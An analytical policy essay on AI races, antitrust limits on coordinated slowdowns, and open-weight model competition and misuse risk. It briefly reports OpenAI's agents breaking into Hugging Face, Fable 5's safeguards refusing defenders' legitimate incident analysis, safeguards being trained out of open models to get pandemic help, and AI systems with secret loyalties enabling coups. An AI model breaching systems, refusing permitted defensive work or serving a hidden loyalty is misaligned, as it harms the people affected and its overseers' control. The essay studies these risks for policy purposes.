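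Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make companies too cautious. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release a product now or test it longer. If being first brings a large share of the market, both may release too early. But if one company's release would show whether the other's similar product is safe, each may wait for the other to take the risk. Early release is more likely when the products share the same underlying technology. If one product is safe, the other is then more likely to be safe too, and a company that waits would face an established rival.

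This result depends partly on mistakes being reversible. In the model of Choi and colleagues, a company can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a pathogen, which a company cannot recall. The older race model fits that case better.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues about the effect of information, but the two papers study different kinds of information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, and information tells them who is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's two companies keep advancing a dangerous technology until they choose to stop, and each can respond when it learns what its rival has just done. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than a definite point. If they find out too slowly,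 both may continue until disaster strikes. But better monitoring can also tempt a company to wait for its rival to stop first. A monopolist in their model is not perfectly safe either, since it keeps going until the added risk outweighs the added profit.

There is little direct evidence to choose between these models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, and their position and their opponent's behaviour affected how safely they played. But an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and the researchers had not planned those analyses in advance.

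Companies' actions are also ambiguous. Anthropic decided it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead, as a race model would predict. The model would not predict OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI made that decision under intense scrutiny.

### Do buyers punish unsafe AI?

On 15 September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown by arguing that competition makes AI safer. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also pointed to the "significant liability" that AI companies face, and said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe without asking rivals to do the same (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).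 He supported independent evaluators too (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

For ordinary accidents, economic theory partly supports him. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) imagines travel agencies that all use the same company's model to answer customers. A chatbot that gives wrong legal advice about a cancellation damages the agency's reputation. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their combined profits. The company that supplies the model may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks.

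Tsoy's result differs from that of the race models mainly because different people are harmed. A travel agency loses customers when its chatbot fails. But when a hacker uses a model to attack a hospital, the model does exactly what its user asks, so no unhappy customer switches to a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of sexual images made of a person without consent, which harm the victim but not the user or the developer. It adds that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival.

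Liability could correct this, and Choi and colleagues calculate how much of it a company without competitors would need to bear. Suppose a release would bring the company $1 billion in profit and its customers another $2 billion in benefits. The company gets a third of the total benefit, so it makes the right decision if it also pays for a third of any harm. This might work for a $300 million accident. But if an epidemic did $3 trillion of damage, the company would owe $1 trillion, which almost no company could pay. Competition makes the problem worse, because even a company with the right liability might release early to get ahead of a rival.

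Buyers also need to know which products are unsafe. The Civitas Institute, a research centre at the University of Texas at Austin, makes its case for a competitive frontier conditional on this and thinks disclosure laws such as SB 53 help. Disclosure is one way a threshold tool would make competition work better, because customers who read safety reports could reward a careful developer, though mainly for preventing harms they expect to suffer themselves.

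### The danger of having too few developers

Having fewer companies also creates risks that most race models leave out. Much of the economy could depend on the same faulty model, as Vipra and Korinek warned. CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, warns that a dominant AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's power over it. But CNAS also says that a more decentralised market could make it harder to control access to powerful AI.

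More companies do not necessarily bring more variety. A hundred coding tools built on the same model share its flaws, and Choi and colleagues note that most advanced language systems derive from a small set of models. A regulator who wants to avoid a single point of failure should therefore count the independently developed models that important services use.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a broader case against concentration. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They therefore prefer resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to "nonproliferation", or limiting who can have powerful AI. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates the technology in a few companies and creates single points of failure. They would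 put many defences outside the model. A request for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud when it arrives.

This is convincing for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where defenders can learn from many small attacks and use AI themselves. It is less convincing for an engineered epidemic, which could kill a great many people before anyone made a vaccine. The case for resilience also depends on AI spreading gradually. If AI systems soon automated AI research, institutions might have much less time to adapt than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

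Some researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously also see concentrated power as a danger in itself. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would eventually run a single project to build superintelligence. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined the idea later that year in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They thought its overall effect on racing was unclear, because it would end the race among Western companies but could intensify the one with China. They leaned against a single project mainly because it would put too much power in one place.

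In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how that power could be abused. Someone who wants to seize control of a country normally needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work might obey one leader or have secret loyalties. If only one organisation had the most capable systems, outsiders could not easily detect this or resist. By that reasoning, rivals are a valuable check even if they also speed up the race. The argument is as speculative as the race models, since nobody has attempted such a coup.

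### Mergers and access to chips

Suppose two of the three leading laboratories wanted to merge and told a competition authority that this would make AI safer. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three labs to 53% with two, but each lab has its own computing power, so removing a lab also removes its chips. A merged company would keep both companies' chips and might move faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closer to modeling a merger by holding the industry's total resources fixed, and they find that consolidation can help in some circumstances. The authority could not tell whether those circumstances applied, and it would struggle to undo the merger if the new company turned out to be careless. The models are too uncertain to justify approving a merger that the authority would otherwise block.

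They do give a reason to distinguish between remedies that help customers and remedies that help new companies reach the frontier. A rule that makes it easier to switch models reduces the reward for being first. Equal access to scarce chips could let Birch, the hypothetical laboratory, train a frontier model and join the race. Birch might also expose a leader's unsafe product or keep one firm from controlling the technology. An authority that orders such access should expect both effects. It has more reason to want minimum safety standards in place before Birch's training run than before a small coding company changes its supplier.

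## Does antitrust law stop rival labs from agreeing to slow down?

Two labs that each cut corners for fear of the other could agree to slow down together. Dario Amodei proposed something close to this in his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" and conceded that antitrust law might be an obstacle.

His plan has three steps, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. First, evaluators from outside bodies such as METR would work inside each laboratory with roughly an employee's access, as federal supervisors do inside large banks. Laboratories in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate would have to pass specified checks before its developer could continue developing or release it. The laboratories might also cap training compute or restrict the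 use of AI to build better AI. Finally, governments would try to extend the limits to undemocratic countries, with inspections to verify compliance.

Anthropic has promised to admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, but an agreement among laboratories raises an antitrust problem. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of agreement were "legally challenging" and might need "waivers of antitrust restrictions". *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

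A lab can pause alone without breaking any law, but it has little reason to. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would mostly change which company led. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every lab to stop its training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) points out that a pause probably works only if the companies commit to it and check on one another, but a plaintiff would use those commitments and checks to prove an illegal agreement.

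### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Under section 1 of the Sherman Act, courts condemn outright price fixing and other "naked" restraints, which have no purpose except to limit competition. An agreement to limit output can be a naked restraint, since companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more.

Under the rule of reason, which covers most other agreements, the plaintiff must first show harm to competition. The companies can then point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a milder restriction would have achieved it.

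A restriction can also escape automatic condemnation if it is "ancillary", meaning that a lawful project reasonably needs it. Someone who sells a bakery may promise not to open another across the street, because the buyer would otherwise pay much less. The same promise between two bakers who have no other business together only divides the market.

The Supreme Court has rejected safety as a justification for agreements that restrict competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In 1990 it also condemned a boycott by Washington lawyers who represented poor defendants and wanted higher fees, though the lawyers argued that better pay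 would improve their clients' defence.

The most favorable precedent for the labs is *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football. The Supreme Court said that judges ordinarily condemn output limits outright, but it weighed this one under the rule of reason because teams must cooperate to have any games to sell. The NCAA still lost, and the comparison doesn't help the labs much because each can train a model without a rival's help.

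### Threat data and joint testing

Suppose Birch, the hypothetical laboratory from earlier sections, discovers that a criminal group has got around its safeguards and is using its model to write malware. Birch tells its rival Alder how the group did it and which accounts were involved. This is the easiest kind of cooperation to defend. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such data is usually technical and very different from prices, output or business plans.

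Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts the exchange of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in reading that exemption to cover AI safety research, but he would prefer an explicit one. A method for getting malware out of a model looks like a cyber threat, but a method for getting instructions for a pathogen fits the act's wording much less well. The act is also temporary, and Congress let it lapse for several weeks in 2025.

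Two channels for sharing information already exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that few details are public. Lau and colleagues report that President Trump's June 2026 executive order also told agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity with the industry. Birch would take a risk only if its engineers started sharing things Alder doesn't need, such as the date of Birch's next release.

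Joint testing carries little antitrust risk. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on the market. Felstead (2026) says in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, but it would carry more antitrust risk because each company would learn what the other was about to sell.

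The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint research venture under the rule of reason, and it lets a company that notifies the government of the venture limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. Birch and Alder could use the act to build shared tests. They could also promise not to train on each other's test results, a good example of an ancillary restraint. A promise that neither would release a model until both had passed would be harder to defend, because the tests work without it.

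### A common release standard

Suppose that Birch, Alder and three other labs agree on a test of whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. If they publish the test and each lab decides alone whether to use it, there is little basis for an antitrust suit. If they all promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed on when to withhold products from the market. A court might still weigh that promise's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright, because industries often agree on technical standards and buyers benefit from knowing that a product meets one.

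But the benefit has to be a kind the court recognises. Birch could make the competition argument that a reliable safety mark helps hospitals choose between models. Arguing that the standard protects strangers from an epidemic would be much closer to the engineers' argument of 1978.

Standards can also keep rivals out. In the early 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association to vote down a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of them in *Allied Tube* (1988). If five companies that keep their model weights secret wrote a release test that no open-weight model could pass, the excluded developers would cite that case.

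A European case shows how a common standard can keep safety low. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a bigger tank lets a car clean more between refills. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen, including its Audi and Porsche brands, agreed on tank sizes and on the distance a car should travel between refills. They had the technology to clean better than the law required, and by agreeing they assured one another that nobody would compete by using it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

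A pause would remove uncertainty about how far a rival will develop its technology, which was the central issue in the car makers' case. The laboratories would claim to be doing more for public health, whereas the car makers had agreed to do less than they could. The Commission also listed cooperation it did not object to, including a common filler neck for the tanks and joint work on software. A release standard therefore has a better chance of being allowed if it is only a minimum. If the five laboratories told one another that passing the test was enough and nobody need go further, they would be doing what the car makers did.

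### A cap on training

The hardest case is the agreement that Amodei's essay mainly discusses. Suppose the five laboratories agree not to start any training run above 10²⁷ operations for six months. Felstead thinks a court could easily treat this as a naked limit on output. The companies would be promising to stop developing products they compete to sell, and the promise would not serve any joint project.

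*Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett (2023), offers a more careful design. A laboratory whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure.
- The developers sign an agreement to pause.
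- Each developer hires the same auditor, and all pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause.

Only the middle two raise a serious antitrust problem. Felstead finds the shared auditor more defensible than a signed agreement because each contract is between a laboratory and its auditor, but a failure at Alder would still stop work at Birch. Landlords who never met have faced antitrust suits for following the same pricing software, and the auditor would connect competitors in much the same way.

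That auditor would also have a lot of power. The American Conservative claims that METR, whose evaluators Amodei has praised, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. The magazine reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and none of this proves bias, but a rival would still have reason to worry if METR or Accenture could stop its training.

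OpenAI's charter contains a promise of this type. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But Felstead argues that assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent, and the two companies would then have agreed that one of them will leave the market.

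If customers sued and proved that the five laboratories' cap had cost them $500 million, the court would triple that to $1.5 billion. Each laboratory is liable for the whole sum and can't make the others contribute, so Birch could owe two and a half times its annual revenue of $600 million. But customers would struggle to prove how much they lost because a particular model was never trained. The laboratories are more likely to face years of legal fees and an order to end the cap. Leading developers already face one lawsuit over an alleged slowdown.

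### What officials can promise

A company that is unsure whether a plan would violate antitrust law can describe it to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to sue. In 2000 the department gave one to an electricity industry research group that wanted to share information about cyber threats. AI labs could already request one for joint testing of unreleased models.

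A letter protects the labs only from the department. State attorneys general and customers can still sue, and a new administration can change its mind. Informal encouragement protects them even less. In a 1940 case over petrol prices, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval from officials could not give immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it. The White House accord of September 2026 would therefore be no defence if its signatories used it to limit training.

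One existing law, the Defense Production Act, might cover a pause. It lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and it gives participants a defence to antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that no option less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The government used the law in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Nobody seems to have used it to reduce an industry's output, and a court might object to that use.

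Guidance could also reduce the uncertainty. From 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, when Lina Khan chaired the FTC and Jonathan Kanter ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and had fallen behind the case law. Khan had said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Andrew Ferguson, who later became FTC chairman, voted against the withdrawal, which Felstead takes as a hint that the agency might write new guidelines. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work.

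### The fight over the waiver

Amodei called for a narrow waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest players.

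Whether antitrust law would stop rival labs from agreeing to slow down depends on what they agree to. A cap at 10²⁷ operations would hold back a leader ready to exceed it and give Birch time to catch up. If all the labs stopped work at once, the leader would keep its lead until work resumed. An agreement to release nothing without a $20 million audit would hurt the newest companies most. The "moat-digging" criticism fits the audit rule best and the cap worst. Critics who call every slowdown a cartel miss these differences, as do companies that ask for a broad exemption before saying how they would use it.

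Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to who would set the pace. Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and is preparing to go public. Hanley and Rao think the request for an antitrust exemption is a ruse and instead propose a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

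Others doubt that the companies need a waiver for most of what they want. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that existing routes, which vary in protection and oversight, leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This argument is right about sharing data and testing models, but it doesn't solve the problem of a binding cap.

Felstead wants Congress to amend the cooperative research act, which excludes agreements that restrict output. The amendment would allow these agreements if the companies could show a link to a specific danger and the process was transparent, temporary and open to review. He would add a separate exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models. He opposes a general exemption for AI companies and expects antitrust enforcers to keep treating the industry as a priority.

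### The exemption in the defence bill

The Senate had taken up the idea before Amodei's essay. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026.

The bill then stalled in the Senate for reasons unrelated to AI. A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, citing military action involving Iran and the bill's cost. The House passed its own version eight days later (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Separate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had also stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

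Negotiators were still combining the two versions of the defence bill in early December. They had agreed to attach three measures on chip exports to China, and people familiar with the talks expected the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The public cannot know whether the exemption has survived until that text is out.

A defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so attaching a contested provision to one is a good way to get it into law, though a poor way to settle its details. Congress needs to debate who may join an antitrust exemption, what they may discuss and when it ends, but members are unlikely to do so while voting on the whole defence budget. If the provision drops out, its supporters will have to start again in January in a Congress that Democrats control. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming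 committee leaders have been lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

### Choosing customers on safety grounds

A developer can also slow the spread of a dangerous ability without an agreement with its rivals, by choosing who gets its model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

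A small security company that competes with CrowdStrike could reasonably make this criticism. CrowdStrike can search for flaws with a tool that the smaller company can't buy at any price, and the private company that decides who gets access owes it no explanation. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, also own shares in Anthropic. But the large partner companies make much of the software that attackers would target, and a model in the hands of thousands of customers would be much harder to keep from criminals.

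Section 1 does not apply if Anthropic made the choice alone, and a security company left out would probably get as little help from antitrust law as Cursor. That would change if the partners had a say in who else could join, because companies that agree to shut out a competitor risk a group boycott charge. A good safeguard would be for Anthropic to publish the conditions for access and admit any security company that meets them, up to the number it can supervise. Officials should do the same, because when the Commerce Department chose in June who could use Mythos 5, it also decided which companies could compete using the best tools.

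### Which agreements need a statute

Whether an agreement between labs is legal under antitrust law depends on whether each lab still decides for itself when to train and release models. Labs can already share technical threat data, test one another's models, admit evaluators and publish common tests, provided they don't discuss prices, customers or release dates. Seeking a review letter would be sensible for work on unreleased models. The legality of a joint promise to withhold models that fail a test is uncertain, and most companies' lawyers would probably advise against one without new guidance. A binding cap or pause needs an act of Congress, unless the government is willing to try using the Defense Production Act.

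Congress could pass an exemption that lets the labs agree to slow down, or a mandate that makes them stop when a model crosses a capability threshold. Felstead prefers the mandate, because a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. A mandate would also bind companies that refuse to take part. Under an exemption, Meta, whose chief executive rejected a coordinated slowdown in September, could keep training while the others paused. For this reason, Amodei wrote that regulation of all American frontier companies was "the most effective method of pacing," so an exemption is his second choice too.

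If Congress can agree only on an exemption, it should cover one published agreement at a time, have an end date, and require a government official to attend the participants' meetings. Participants should be free to adopt stricter limits than the agreement requires, and a newcomer such as Birch should be able to join on the same terms. Congress can exempt the agreement only from American law. Article 101 of the EU treaty expressly covers agreements that limit "technical development", so laboratories that sell in Europe would also have to persuade the European Commission that theirs is lawful.

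## Should open-weight models be encouraged or restricted?

Anthropic could limit Mythos Preview to selected customers because the model ran only on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control, because anyone with enough computing power can then run the model privately, train it further and share the new version. Most developers of open-weight models do not release the training data and code, which a fully open-source model would include.

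Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. If Anthropic had already published the weights of Fable 5 when the Commerce Department restricted it in June, the company could have taken down only its own copy, and everyone who had downloaded the file could have kept using it. This protects customers from an unreliable supplier, but it also prevents a government that has just discovered a dangerous ability from suspending access to the model.

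### The competition case

Open weights make it cheaper to enter the market. By Heim and Koessler's figures, fine-tuning a model that cost $70 million to train would take about 1% as much computing, so a start-up could adapt an open model to summarise medical records for roughly $700,000. Cursor adapted Kimi K2.5 in much the same way.

Open-weight models also make customers less dependent on one supplier. OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor, and the Fable 5 suspension left Anthropic's customers without the model for 18 days. Nobody can cut off a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that a provider can't change or retire an open-weight model that someone else has already built a product on. According to Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI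 War* (2026), Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility" by comparison.

Only OpenAI and its partners can sell access to OpenAI's closed models, but any cloud company can run an open-weight model, so competition between hosts should push its price towards the cost of computing. Developers of closed models then have to justify charging more. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

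On OpenRouter, an American service that sends customers' requests to different models, the volume of paid tokens rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026 while spending rose only 7.6-fold, so the average price fell by 83%, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The average could have fallen because customers moved to cheaper models, even if no seller cut its prices. The figures also don't separate open models from closed ones, so they are consistent with the argument but don't prove it.

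Outsiders can also examine an open model without the developer's permission. New York's hiring auditors usually could not see how a vendor had built its software. With an open-weight model, they could at least test the model itself. AISI says some of its safety research needs access to weights. But the weights don't show the training data, and a congressional report on Chinese models cautioned that ordinary security evaluations might miss problems.

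The best-known statement of this case is the industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. The final list has more than 270 signatories, including Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. OpenAI was not an original signatory but joined later. Two days before the letter appeared, more than 200 start-ups had written to the government through a new group, the Little Tech Association. They warned that a ban on foreign models could create a monopoly for the AI giants, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

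### Who earns money from free weights

It is a little odd that some of the world's largest technology companies signed a letter against concentration. David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West (who helps run the AI Now Institute) and Meredith Whittaker offered an explanation in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They argued that openness alone does little to spread power, because a company that downloads a model still needs computing power, data and skilled staff, and a few large firms control much of the supply of all three. Those firms can also use for free the improvements that outsiders make to an open model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma also doubted, in *Open-Access AI* (2024), that open weights would democratise the technology.

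Suppose a clinic can rent machines to run a large open model for $15,000 a month, or buy access to the same model from a cloud company for $1 per million tokens. Running the model itself would be cheaper only if the clinic used more than 15 billion tokens a month. If it used 100 million, the cloud company would charge it $100. So although the weights are free, most small customers will still buy from a cloud company, quite possibly Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

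Companies sometimes make one product cheap or free so that customers buy more of another product they sell, a strategy economists call commoditising a complement. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) uses this idea to defend open weights, arguing that free software such as Linux moved value to other parts of the industry without destroying it. In AI, though, much of the value would move to chips and cloud computing, which are already the most concentrated layers. Shepard (2026) observes in *Fortune* that wider adoption of open models would help Nvidia sell chips. Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, where most people go to find open models.

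The clinic is still better off than it would be with a closed model, because it can move to another host and keep the same model. So open weights probably weaken the developers' market power but leave the cloud companies' mostly intact, and perhaps increase demand for cloud services. A government that wants competition among both developers and cloud companies would also need the equal-access and switching rules.

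Openness is also a business decision that a company can reverse. Meta was for years the leading American publisher of open weights, but it kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed. It has since released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and plans to open Muse Spark 1.2. Singh's *Nvidia's CEO exit puts its open-weight AI push in focus* reports that Jensen Huang's departure as chief executive in November put Nvidia's commitment to open weights in question. A start-up can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but has no right to later versions.

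### The misuse case

A developer that keeps its weights private has several defences against misuse. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, screens questions and answers with separate software, and watches for and bans suspicious accounts. When someone finds a way round these safeguards, the developer can fix them, and if that fails, it can withdraw the model.

Publishing the weights removes nearly all of these defences. The screening software runs on the developer's servers, so it doesn't protect a copy on someone else's computer, and nobody can monitor that copy or ban its user. The model's trained refusals remain, but a person who has the weights can often train them away quickly and cheaply. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a researcher asking a Chinese model with its safeguards removed for help in starting a pandemic,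 and the model answering. The example shows that the refusals were gone, but not that the answer would have worked.

Microsoft and the other signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued mainly that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders can't see, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

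Opponents of restrictions gained an example that same month, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but the model's safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish defence from attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", according to Hugging Face's head of machine learning, quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

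Amodei answered the letter in a statement for Anthropic in late July. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban. But he doubted that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology, where a capable model might speed up work on a pandemic virus while a vaccine would take years to make and distribute. Anthropic competes with open models, so it has a commercial interest in that view. His point about time is still hard to dismiss, because the Hugging Face case concerns computer security and provides very little evidence about epidemics.

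### Measuring the added danger

Both sides can make their case look better by choosing what to compare an open model with, so researchers ask about marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and older open ones. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it. Researchers name a specific threat and work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it. They then look for evidence that open models make it worse, ask how hard the new danger would be to defend against, and state their assumptions.

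Suppose 200 people a year attempt some kind of attack, and 2% succeed with the tools they already have. A new open model raises the success rate to 3%. Six attacks now succeed each year, but the model's marginal risk is two attacks a year, because four would have succeeded anyway. It would be wrong to blame the model for all six, or to conclude from the other four that it makes no difference.

Approving releases based on marginal risk can also let small increases in risk add up. If each of ten successive models raises the success rate by a tenth over the previous model's, each release looks harmless, but together they raise it from 2% to about 5.2%. A regulator should therefore compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with recent models.

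The best current evidence is on hacking. In its July study, AISI gave open and closed models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that a person with some technical background could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

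AISI also used a harder test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks have no active defenders.

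AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI, which compares models' general abilities across many benchmarks, has put the lag at about four months. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The safeguards on the open models did little to hinder AISI.

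The lag may be longer for the hardest attacks than for ordinary ones, so these figures don't mean that today's most dangerous hacking abilities will be freely available in half a year. AISI's July comparison used closed models released before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would have brought open models to that level between August and November. But when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder.

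There is stronger evidence that AI models know biology than that their knowledge helps beginners. The best models now beat specialists by up to 60% on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But answering a question is much easier than growing cells without contaminating them. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and half had only the internet, and all attempted a series of tasks that together resemble work with viruses.

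About 5.2% of the AI group (four people) completed the core tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group (five people). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight handicap) to 2.6 times (a large benefit).

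The trial is reassuring about novices working alone with mid-2025 models. Its results may not hold for people with training or for the open models of late 2026, which are probably more capable than the ones the participants used. Nobody has published a similar trial with newer models. There is good evidence that open weights somewhat increase the danger of hacking, at least for a few months at a time. For biology the evidence is thin, and the possible harm is much greater.

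### How the law treats open weights

The EU AI Act places much lighter requirements on ordinary open models than on the largest ones. Developers of general-purpose models must normally keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on their models. They are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or excludes companies with more than a set number of users, so some models that anyone can download are not exempt.

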